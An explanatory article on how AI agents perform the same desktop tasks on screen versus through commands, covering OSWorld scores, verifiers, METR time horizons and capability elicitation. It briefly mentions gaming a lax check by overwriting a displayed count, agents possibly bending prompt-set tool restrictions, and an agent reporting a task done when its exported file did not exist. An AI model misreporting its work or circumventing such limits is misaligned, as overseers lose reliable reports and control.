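# How well AI models do the same work directly and through software tools

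## The ways a model can carry out one task

An AI model can often do the same task in more than one way. Asked for a chart, it can generate the chart directly as an image, write code that draws it, send written instructions to charting software, or operate that software's menus on screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each route from request to result is a *pathway*. Researchers compare pathways because a model's success rate, mistakes and costs may differ between them. The comparison also matters for safety, because a test of whether a model can do damage, or will agree to, may use only one pathway, and its result may not hold for the others.

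The cleanest way to study the question is a *matched comparison*, which changes only the pathway and keeps the goal, the starting state and the check on the result the same.

### One threshold, four routes

Suppose a factory's monitoring dashboard lists readings of 62, 86 and 97 from three machines. It marks any reading above 80 in red and shows the number of alerts, currently two, in a corner. A supervisor asks only for the threshold to be raised to 90, but the reading of 86 should also lose its red marking, and the alert count should fall to one.

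An image model receives a picture of the dashboard with the request and returns another picture. It has to change the threshold from 80 to 90, remove the red from the 86 and change the count from 2 to 1, while leaving everything else as it was. No program compares 86 with 90, so if the model changes the threshold but leaves the count at 2, no software catches the inconsistency. Even a flawless picture leaves the factory's real dashboard set to 80, so this method works for a mock-up in a slide deck but not for a supervisor who wants the alarm to stop.

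A language model can instead answer with code, such as a web page that contains the readings and the new threshold. A renderer (here an ordinary browser) then draws the page. If the code includes a rule that counts the readings above the threshold, the browser calculates that there is one alert. If the model just types "Alerts: 1" into the page, it has done the count itself and could have got it wrong. In both cases the model never receives a picture of the result, so a label that runs off the edge of the page goes uncorrected.

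An agent that uses commands starts from the dashboard's existing files. It searches them for the threshold, edits the line, runs the renderer and inspects the output. If the number 80 occurs in both the visible label and the rule, the agent might change only the label. The new picture would still show two alerts, so the agent, unlike the model that wrote its web page in one go, could then find the rule, correct it and render again.

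Finally, the model can use a graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, buttons and menus that people use. A GUI agent opens the dashboard program, finds the cell that holds the 80, clicks it, types 90 and saves. The program recalculates the count, so the agent doesn't have to do the arithmetic. But the agent may click the neighbouring cell, type the new value after the old one and get 8090, or close the window without saving.

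The repainted picture and the newly written web page are *native output*, which the model produces itself without operating any software. The two agents deliver *tool-mediated output*, which comes from software the model operates. The model usually sends commands to that software through an application programming interface (API), a set of named functions that other programs can call, or a command-line interface (CLI), where each instruction is a typed line of text.

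In *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) compare two ways an agent can book a one-hour meeting. With the right API and login, an agent makes a single call. A GUI agent opens the calendar's web page, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to confirm. The researchers expect the API call to be faster and more reliable, because every extra step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes finishes a 30-step task only about 55% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect of extra steps. But a GUI agent can try anything visible on the screen, whereas an API offers only the functions its developers chose to expose.

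Working systems mix API calls and clicking. Zhang and colleagues describe UFO, a Microsoft agent that calls an application's own API where one exists and clicks where none does. Describing an agent by its pathway therefore means stating which methods it may use, and sometimes also checking which ones it used.

### The agent loop

An *agent* is a model run in a loop: it acts, receives the result and acts again. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, set out this loop formally for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built on ordinary desktop software. At step t the computer is in some state sₜ, which takes in the open windows, the files on disk and everything else about the machine. The agent never receives that whole state. It receives an observation oₜ, which is a partial view of the state together with the user's request, and produces an action aₜ. The computer then moves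 to a new state,

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ),

where T stands for whatever the software does in response. A new observation follows, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible or runs out of steps. The limit was 15 steps in the original experiments. A score between 0 and 1 comes only at the end.

For the dashboard, the agent's first observation is the request and an image of the screen. The agent outputs an action such as click(412, 236), which activates the threshold cell, and the next image shows a highlighted 80. The agent types 90 and presses Enter, and the program updates the count. The screen shows only part of the state, though, and may look the same whether or not the file on disk has changed. An agent that stops here because the screen looks right has not finished the task.

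A GUI agent's observations come in two main forms. One is a *screenshot*, an image of the whole screen, which is 1920 by 1080 pixels in OSWorld's standard setting. The model must locate the element that an instruction refers to precisely enough to click it, which researchers call *grounding*. A small button covers a few hundred of the screen's roughly two million pixels.

An *accessibility tree* is a structured text description of the same interface, of the kind used by screen readers for blind people. It lists the elements with their names, positions and sizes. A model can copy a button's coordinates from the tree instead of estimating them from an image, so even a model that can't process images can operate a GUI. But the trees are large. The raw ones in OSWorld ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), so Xie and colleagues had to filter them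 into a compact table. Some software also supports accessibility trees poorly.

GUI agents also write code. In OSWorld, every mouse movement and keystroke is a line of Python, and an agent may even put clicks inside a loop. Commands and GUI actions can therefore both reach the computer as text, but a command refers to a file, function or setting, while a GUI action refers to a screen position or a key.

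### Harness and verifier

A model only produces output, such as the text "click(412, 236)". Another program, called the *harness*, has to take that text, move the pointer, capture the next screenshot and send it back. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also count the standing instructions, the list of available tools, the memory of earlier steps, the rules for retrying and the handling of passwords as part of the harness. They attribute a result to a configured system made up of the model, the harness, the environment it acts in and the user who delegates the task. Changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

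In the first OSWorld experiments, OpenAI's vision model GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when the harness added the accessibility tree. But the same addition lowered the score of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 5.80% to 3.48%.

The other component is the *verifier*, a program that checks whether the final state of a file or application meets the task's requirements. In OSWorld, the verifier uses one function to fetch the relevant part of the final state, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and another to test it, for instance by checking that no cookies from Amazon remain. A verifier for the dashboard would open the saved file and confirm that the threshold is 90, that one alert remains and that the readings are unchanged.

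Such a check doesn't depend on how the agent did the task, so it can grade a command-using agent and a GUI agent by the same standard, as a matched comparison requires. Comparisons that include painted images need another grading method, because the image model's picture contains no threshold setting to read. A check also catches only the errors its author thought to look for. If it tested only the displayed count, an agent could pass by typing a 1 over the formula. Xie and colleagues corrected their 134 checking functions over several rounds and still expected some wrong verdicts.

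### OSWorld's scores from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld became the usual benchmark for screen use. Its main set has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, drawn from forums, tutorials and everyday use. The tasks use programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor, and about a quarter span several applications. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit for saying so. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset, so every agent starts from the same files and open windows.

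The best agent in the original study, from April 2024, was GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree as text. It completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. No model completed more than 5.80% from screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor grounding and a lack of knowledge about how particular programs work. Agents also repeated useless actions and had trouble when an unexpected window appeared. GPT-4 completed 20.83% of operating-system tasks, many of which suit typed commands, but only 3.58% of tasks on office documents. People completed between 70% and 75% of the tasks in every category.

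Later announcements rely on the human score of 72%, which came from computer science students who had not used the software before. Their median task took under two minutes. A higher score therefore shows only that an agent did better than capable beginners on short tasks.

Progress was quick. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which worked from raw screen pixels with a virtual mouse and keyboard, reached 38.1%, up from a previous best of 22.0%. OpenAI also published some small trials, in which the agent's performance was uneven. It entered a shopping list into a to-do application in all ten attempts, but formatted text correctly in an unfamiliar online editor in only four out of ten. It found a hall for hire in London eight times out of ten when given detailed hints about the website, and three times out of ten when the request was vaguer.

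By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, according to the blog post *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). OSWorld-Verified is a corrected release of the benchmark, so these scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. They also don't measure screen use alone, since agents working through the command line completed about half of the same tasks. In June, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Scores were now so high that the test had begun to distinguish less well between the best models.

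Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average, which allows two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average credit earned per task. The gap between them is wide. In the table, the results for Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, and the other two come from Steel.dev, a site that collects agents' scores. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

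| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | about 60% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | about 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about 43% |

When Claude Opus 5 fails a task, it has typically done more than half of the work. Whether that partial work is useful depends on the task. For example, a dashboard with the right threshold and the wrong readings may be worse than one that nobody touched. The model's completion rate also depends on how much it is set to reason, rising from 33.01% of tasks at the medium setting to 44.33% at the maximum.

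Developers often publish the partial score, which is easy to mistake for the share of tasks completed. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, but no figure for full completion. When Snorkel AI ran the model, it got nearly the same partial score, but the model fully completed only 27.34% of the tasks.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported better vision, among other gains, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI promised better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The scores above predate both launches, so they probably understate what the best agents can now do on a screen.

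## When two tests measure the same skill

An OSWorld score describes one model working in one way, and it leaves open how the same model would have done by another route. Finding out takes two scores. The *gap* between two pathways is the difference in one model's success rate when it attempts the same tasks through each of them:

gap = S(screen) − S(commands),

where S is the share of runs that pass the verifier. A model that passes 60% of the tasks on screen and 45% through commands has a gap of 15 percentage points in favour of the screen.

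Average scores don't show, though, whether a model passes the same tasks by both pathways. If it passes the same 50 tasks out of 100 by both, the choice of pathway makes no difference. If it passes 50 on screen and the other 50 through commands, the gap between the averages is also zero, but picking the right pathway for each task would raise its score from 50% to 100%. Researchers therefore need results for each task, and several runs of each, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *HybridCUA* (2026), a study of agents that combine screens and commands, has this design. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted each of 3,000 tasks 16 times on screen only, 16 times through commands only and 16 times with both available, for a total of 144,000 runs.

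### What has to stay the same

For the factory dashboard, the instruction to both agents should be "raise the alert threshold to 90", because telling them to click the cell and type 90 would describe one pathway. Both should start from the same saved file, and the same verifier should open it afterwards. Both must also use the same model with the same reasoning setting, since changing that setting moved Claude Opus 5's score by 11 points on OSWorld 2.0. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison on 440 desktop tasks, also restricts what each agent may do, since a screen agent that opens a terminal and types commands is no longer using the screen pathway.

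Matching the two tests keeps difficulties they share from distorting the comparison. For example, Epoch AI found many OSWorld instructions ambiguous. One tells the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. A model that guesses wrong will probably fail whether it works directly or through software tools, which lowers both scores but barely changes the gap between them.

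The time budget is harder to match. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop tasks with automatic checks, 343 tasks suited both screens and commands. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 141 seconds per task through commands, while GPT-5.4 averaged 288 seconds on screen and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622. Under a five-minute limit, a typical Claude Code run would finish early and a typical Sonnet run would be stopped less than halfway through. A step limit also favors commands, because a single command can run a script that edits a thousand cells. When *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents with a cap of 50 steps, the command agents averaged 10.7 steps per task and the screen agents 18.6.

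The result of even a perfectly matched test depends on which tasks it includes. The 45 phone tasks came from a suite designed to favour commands, with jobs such as filtering many items by several conditions, and every command agent beat every screen agent. *OpenComputer* only removed applications that a terminal couldn't handle, and its screen agents passed more tasks than its command agents. The two studies also used different models, so the reversal can't be attributed to the tasks alone. Still, anyone who quotes a gap should state what kind of work it comes from.

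### Runs that don't finish

When an agent reaches its action limit before finishing a task, it isn't obvious how to score the run. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes an agent that had to change one setting in the code editor VS Code. When it could use both the screen and commands, it found the setting on screen, wrote the new value into the settings file and finished after 12 screen actions and 5 commands. With only the screen, it searched and clicked through the settings until it had used all 60 permitted actions, and it scored 0.

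Zero seems fair there, since the agent never got the right setting in place. But an agent that is one click from saving its work when time runs out also gets zero, and if many runs end this way the scoring rule can decide which pathway wins. Here are invented results for one model on 100 tasks with a ten-minute limit:

| | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and passed | 48 | 57 |
| Finished and failed | 12 | 38 |
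| Unfinished | 40 | 5 |
| Success rate, unfinished runs counted as failures | 48% | 57% |
| Success rate, unfinished runs dropped | 80% | 60% |

For the same set of runs, agents using commands score 9 points higher than agents using the screen if unfinished runs count as failures, but 20 points lower if those runs are excluded.

Counting timed-out runs as failures is right for measuring whether an agent delivers within ten minutes, but not whether it could do the work at all. With unlimited time, the screen agent might have passed anywhere from 48 to 88 tasks and the command agent from 57 to 62, so these results don't settle which is better. Dropping the timed-out runs is usually worse, because the two agents are then scored on different sets of tasks. The dropped tasks were probably the long ones, which would make the screen agent's 80% come from an easier set than the command agent's 60%.

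When the harness crashes, the agent didn't cause the failure, so it makes sense to run the task again. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

Unfinished work by people raises the same problem. METR estimates how long a task takes by timing human experts. It leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In January 2026, one of its researchers wrote for METR that an attempt abandoned after some number of hours could instead count as evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting attempts this way would raise the estimated task lengths.

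### Pictures from code, hidden helpers and terminal shortcuts

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give an example that shows why "the same task" can be hard to define. Kevin can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester could give him vases to judge or ask him to list the features that set genuine ones apart. Both are reasonable tests of the ability, and Kevin might pass one and fail the other. Harding and Sharadin argue that somebody has to choose the test items and define success before anyone can evaluate a claim about ability.

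Whether two models face the same test can depend on what counts as success. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), for example, is a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours, which a browser turns into a picture. When asked for a bicycle, an image model produces pixels and a language model can write SVG code. Both are native output. The two models face the same test if a viewer only has to recognise a bicycle. But the SVG file has a large advantage if a designer must be able to recolour the wheels later without touching the frame, because the wheels are separate objects in the file.

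Psychologists call a test *construct valid* when it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for applying Cronbach and Meehl's older account of this idea to language models. On that account, researchers can trust a test when its results relate to other measurements as a theory of the ability predicts. For example, if painting a bicycle and writing code to draw one both relied on a general skill at composing pictures, models that did well at one should tend to do well at the other.

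When a user asks a chat product for a picture, the language model writes a description and a separate image model generates the picture, which appears in the conversation as if one model had done everything. Comparing a bicycle picture made this way with one the language model draws in SVG code changes both the model and the route. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that people use "large language model" both for a function that predicts the next token and for the whole product built around it. Harding and Sharadin's rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, so a tester could treat the product as one system and compare its two routes, as long as the conclusion is about the product.

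OSWorld is the most consequential case. Its verifiers check only the final state, so an agent can often complete a task without using the graphical interface. One Epoch AI author went through all 361 tasks in common use, and another reviewed a random sample. They judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in roughly another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. One task is to fill each blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short script can do. Some agents write such scripts even when their harness includes no tool for running code. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect contact details into a spreadsheet, it installed two Python packages for handling tables.

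*Towards Universal Digital Agents* tested this directly in May 2026 by running coding agents inside the OSWorld-Verified machines with only the text of each task and no special program for controlling the screen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 54.0% of the tasks with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code passed 49.9% with Claude Opus 4.7. Working on screen, the same two models had scored 78.7% and 78.0%, about 25 and 28 points higher. The blog post also gives audited scores of 71.8% and 68.5% for the coding agents, which would shrink the gaps to about 7 and 10 points. But it gives no audited scores for the screen agents, so the comparison is no longer matched. If the audit corrected faulty checks, the screen agents' scores might have risen too.

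OSWorld's official leaderboard now separates agents that have an extra channel for running code from those that don't. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official one, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without such a channel and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%. An agent limited to mouse and keyboard may still open a terminal window and type commands.

### An unmatched comparison: METR's time horizons

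A well-known set of figures seems to show a huge gap between screens and code. It comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, then

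P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (For multiple-choice tests, METR adds a term for lucky guesses.) When t equals h, the probability is 50%. With β at 0.6, an agent with a two-minute horizon would complete about 35% of four-minute tasks.

METR applied this formula to nine existing benchmarks. On the software, mathematics and science benchmarks, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and on WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

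No model did the same work both ways, so these results don't show that a model loses almost all its ability when it has to use a screen. The software tasks and the screen tasks differed in content, starting state, verifier and harness, and the human times came from different people under different conditions. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of the recorded demonstrations by the human success rate of 72.36%. It had only overall scores, so it assumed the slope of 0.6 from its software tests instead of measuring one. The agents' scores came from a public leaderboard where developers had used various harnesses.

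"Screen use" is also an imprecise description of what was slow. OSWorld agents worked from images, and METR mentions poor mouse accuracy as a possible cause of their failures. But WebArena agents also had short horizons, even though they worked from the text structure of web pages.

Comparisons across domains can mislead even when the interface stays the same. Epoch AI reported that Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to chess and calculated horizons of hours or days for computers of the early 1990s. Those horizons did not help predict how soon computers would write software.

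The figures are also old. METR's horizons for computer use describe the best agents as of March 2025, and the top OSWorld score was only 42.5% when Epoch AI discussed the chess example that year. If every OSWorld task took a person 2.6 minutes, the median after METR's correction, METR's formula would convert that score to a horizon of just under two minutes, and the August 2026 score of 86.0% to about 21 minutes. This rough estimate extrapolates well beyond the length of most of the tasks, and OSWorld's makers have since revised the benchmark, so it shows only that the horizon has grown a lot. Software horizons have grown too, by about six times in the nine months to January 2026, so the ratio between the two may or may not have narrowed.

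On OSWorld's own tasks, where the comparison is much more closely matched, the coding agents of 2026 did worse than the screen agents. METR's figures show that models were further along in some kinds of work than in others, but not how well models would do the same work by a different method.

### What a failure says about the model

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates *competence*, which is what a system knows, from *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. One of its examples is infants, who drop their toys but still seem to expect objects to fall. When researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. An agent that works out the right threshold but clicks the neighbouring cell is much like an infant who drops a toy because of poor motor control.

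Testing a skill in a different way can also confirm that it is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the only reason. So researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to talk.

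*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over the same point. Language models did well on puzzles that required continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the models did worse because the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which they did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

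Testers can check an explanation like this by giving the model the correct answer to the step they suspect. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines two success rates for doing this with models that process images as well as text. *Natural capability* is the success rate on the unmodified task, and *intrinsic capability* is the success rate when the tester provides correct answers to the steps the task depends on. For the dashboard, the tester could give the agent the exact coordinates of the threshold cell. If success rose from 30% to 85%, grounding would have caused most of the failures.

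We risk explaining away every failure like this, but people already make the same allowance for each other. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of ignoring human slips while counting every slip by a model. The students who tried the original OSWorld tasks failed 28% of them, and nobody concluded that they couldn't use a computer.

Harding and Sharadin say a model is able to do something if, under at least some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Background conditions include the prompt, the settings and the software around the model. "Trying" means only that the task is the best explanation of the output, and testers can check this by changing the request. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, the answer should change when 34 becomes 35 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer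 57 to everything gets the sum right but fails this check.

Harding and Sharadin would discard outputs that aren't attempts, such as refusals. That is a better reason to exclude a run than its failure to finish. An agent that clicks through menus for ten minutes without finishing has still attempted the task, so its run should stay in the results.

One objection is that if any conditions will do, a tester could put the answer in the prompt and declare the model capable. Requiring the model to try the task rules out most such tricks, because a model that copies the answer isn't doing the task. A harder case is a model trained so that it never attempts a harmful request, whatever the prompt. It might still succeed if it tried, so the definition counts it as capable, though most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action realistically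 open to the model would lead to success.

Their account is less helpful for tools. They treat the software around a model as background, but also accept that complicated enough software creates a new model, and it is hard to say at what point that happens. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research instead define a system's capabilities in terms of its *available affordances*, the resources and opportunities for action it has. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain by using those. Its *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding the numbers is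 outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones, because it can find an online calculator.

This fits pathways well. If a harness provides only a mouse and keyboard but the desktop has a terminal, the agent can still run commands, so removing the command tool hasn't removed the pathway. It works less well for absolute capability, because no finite set of tests can rule out success with every imaginable set of tools, and a powerful enough tool does the whole job by itself, as a calculator does with addition. Claims about a particular model with particular tools are narrower, but a tester can check them.

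### Elicitation, and why success counts for more

*Elicitation* is the search for prompts, tools and training that bring out a model's best performance. Safety testers rely on it because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. METR's staff do this on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets separate prevents them from tuning the harness to the tasks used for scoring.

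Training a model may create an ability instead of revealing one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient. If a very small amount of training is enough, they take that as indirect evidence that the ability was already present.

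Elicitation also complicates the matched comparison. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving two models identical prompts may be unfair if the prompt suits one of them better. The same problem arises with pathways, since advice on where to click is useless to an agent that types commands. It makes more sense to write instructions that suit each pathway and to put equal effort into each set.

A success is therefore more informative than a failure. A tester can show that a model can do something by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably does it, but showing that it can't means ruling out success under any conditions. Suppose a capable agent passes 60% of its runs through some pathway, and an incapable one passes 2%, by luck or because of a faulty check. The capable agent is then 30 times as likely to pass a single run, while the incapable one is only about 2.5 times as likely to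 fail it (98% against 40%).

Ten failures in a row would make the odds nearly 8,000 to 1 if the runs were independent, but they aren't. An agent that lacks a command it needs will fail all ten times for the same reason. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

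The advantage of success as evidence depends heavily on that 2%, however. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that neither a single pass nor a single failure settles whether an agent has a capacity, and that a pass is very weak evidence if the verifier is lax. In one OSWorld task, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. Epoch AI found that the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. If half of incapable agents could pass a test like that, capable agents would be only 1.2 times as likely to pass as incapable ones.

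A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have ruled out other obvious explanations. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither trouble seeing the shapes nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this, so the networks probably did lack some ability. With an agent, testers can similarly narrow down the cause of a failure by letting it try the same task another way. If it changes the dashboard's threshold correctly through commands but fails on screen, it evidently understood the request and went wrong somewhere between reading the screenshot and clicking.

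## Screens against commands on matched desktop tasks

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran a matched comparison of agents working on screen and agents working through commands. The 440 desktop tasks covered 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the LibreOffice programs and Zoom. A run passed only if the final state met every requirement.

Most of the tasks came from *OpenComputer*, where the instructions tended to spell out the steps on screen. Zhou and colleagues rewrote them to describe only the result, dropped tasks that made sense in just one pathway, and added others to balance the set. They also used only applications for which the open-source project CLI-Anything offers a *skill layer*, a prepared set of commands that an agent can use to operate the application. For example, the skill layer for the diagram editor draw.io has commands that add pages, labelled shapes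 and connectors.

Screen agents weren't allowed to open a terminal or a scripting console. Command agents could read files with ordinary shell commands but had to make every change through the skill layer. They weren't allowed to edit a spreadsheet file directly with a short Python script, as many programmers would. If the skill layer offered no way to do a task, the agent had to declare it infeasible. These rules were set in the prompt, so they held only as far as the agents followed them.

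Three models worked both ways, with Codex or Claude Code as the harness for commands:

| Model | Passed on screen | Passed through commands | Seconds per task on screen | Seconds per task through commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 | 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 | 249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 | 209 |

Each of the three models tested both ways scored 24 to 35 points higher on screen than with commands. Their command scores were surprisingly similar, given that their screen scores differed by ten points. The skill layer doesn't seem to have capped those command scores, because GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% of tasks with the same commands. The study gives no screen score for GPT-5.5, so its gap is unknown. GPT-5.5 passed 64.1% of document tasks, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4, and 47.2% of spreadsheet tasks, compared with none for GPT-5.4.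 Missing commands therefore can't explain all of GPT-5.4's spreadsheet failures, unless GPT-5.5 took more liberties with the rules.

Commands were faster per attempt, but slower per passed task for GPT-5.4 and both Claude models. For GPT-5.4, dividing the average time by the pass rate gives about 770 seconds per passed task on screen and 1,050 through commands. Some command runs were probably short because the agent found no suitable command and gave up.

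### Filling in the missing commands

To find out how much of the shortfall came from gaps in the skill layer, Zhou and colleagues examined every checkpoint, a single condition that a verifier can test, such as the name of an audio track. They compared the verifier's code with the skill layer's code to see whether some command could reliably produce the required state, and found one for 37.6% of checkpoints. GPT-5.5 could still pass 48.2% of the tasks, probably because the coverage figure counts each checkpoint once, however many tasks rely on it. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 write or repair commands for the remaining checkpoints, test them against the real verifiers and update the documentation, until coverage reached 100%.

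With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks, 21 points more than before the repairs and 10 points more than the best screen agent. Its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues call this an upper bound because the repair was based on the tests themselves. If a verifier read a particular field in a saved Audacity project, the new command wrote that field. Developers building commands for real users don't know what tasks those users will bring or how the results will be checked, so the repaired skill layer would again lack commands for some new tasks. The 69.3% is therefore the highest score this agent could expect from better coverage. A stronger model might do better with the same commands, so it isn't a limit on commands in general. The comparison with the screen also favors commands, because only the commands, not the applications' menus, were changed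 to suit the verifiers, and the screen score came from the older GPT-5.4.

### Results by type of work

The averages hide very large differences between kinds of work. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

| Type of work | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
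| Notes and references | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 36.8% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 9.4% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
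| Game development | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.4 did better through commands in only two categories, CAD and game development, and did equally well both ways in visual design. The visual design result is surprising, but many of those tasks require a diagram with a certain structure, and the verifier doesn't check how it looks. One task requires a drawing of a server cluster with 12 labelled shapes and at least nine connectors. A single command can create a labelled shape or connect two named shapes. On screen, the agent has to place each box, type into it and drag a line from one to the next.

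In another draw.io task, which called for a four-page diagram of a software system, all the command agents passed and all the screen agents failed, running out of steps with most of the pages still missing. The reverse happened when the task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. On screen, this takes a menu command and some typing, but the skill layer couldn't reliably write a label track into the saved project.

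Repairing the commands produced a net gain of 93 passed tasks, about two-thirds of them in audio, graphics debugging, and notes and references. Web tasks didn't improve, and spreadsheets and documents got slightly worse, even though the commands could now satisfy every checkpoint. Those two categories fell by only two or three tasks each, which may be chance. The percentages also imply that there were only 17 web tasks, so one task changes the web pass rate by about six points. Still, something other than missing commands must have limited GPT-5.5 on web tasks.

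### How the runs failed

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 failed runs in which GPT-5.5 used commands and 80 in which GPT-5.4 used the screen, and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 75 of the 80 command failures to the skill layer, either because it lacked an operation or because a command didn't do what its documentation described. In one of these runs, the agent had to relabel four objects in a file from the CAD program FreeCAD. The skill layer tried to read the file as if it were in its own project format and crashed. The agent found no other permitted way to do it and declared the task infeasible.

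Other command failures came from details that an application fills in automatically when a person uses it. One task was to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document and label it "Planet". On screen, FreeCAD gives the new object the internal name "Sphere", and the user changes only the visible label. The command agent also changed the internal name to "Planet", so the verifier found no object called "Sphere" and failed every check on its properties. Many users would have been happy with that file, but in cases like this the verifier checks for the result that working on screen would have produced, which biases the comparison slightly towards the screen.

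Agents also guessed at settings they couldn't inspect. When asked to change Audacity's default sample format, one agent changed a setting with a plausible name and left the real one unchanged.

In 49 of the 80 failures on screen, the agent did things in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too soon. In the other 31, it never found the right menu or control. Some agents also didn't check their work. One created three labels in Audacity correctly, went through the export dialog and reported that it was done, but the exported file didn't exist.

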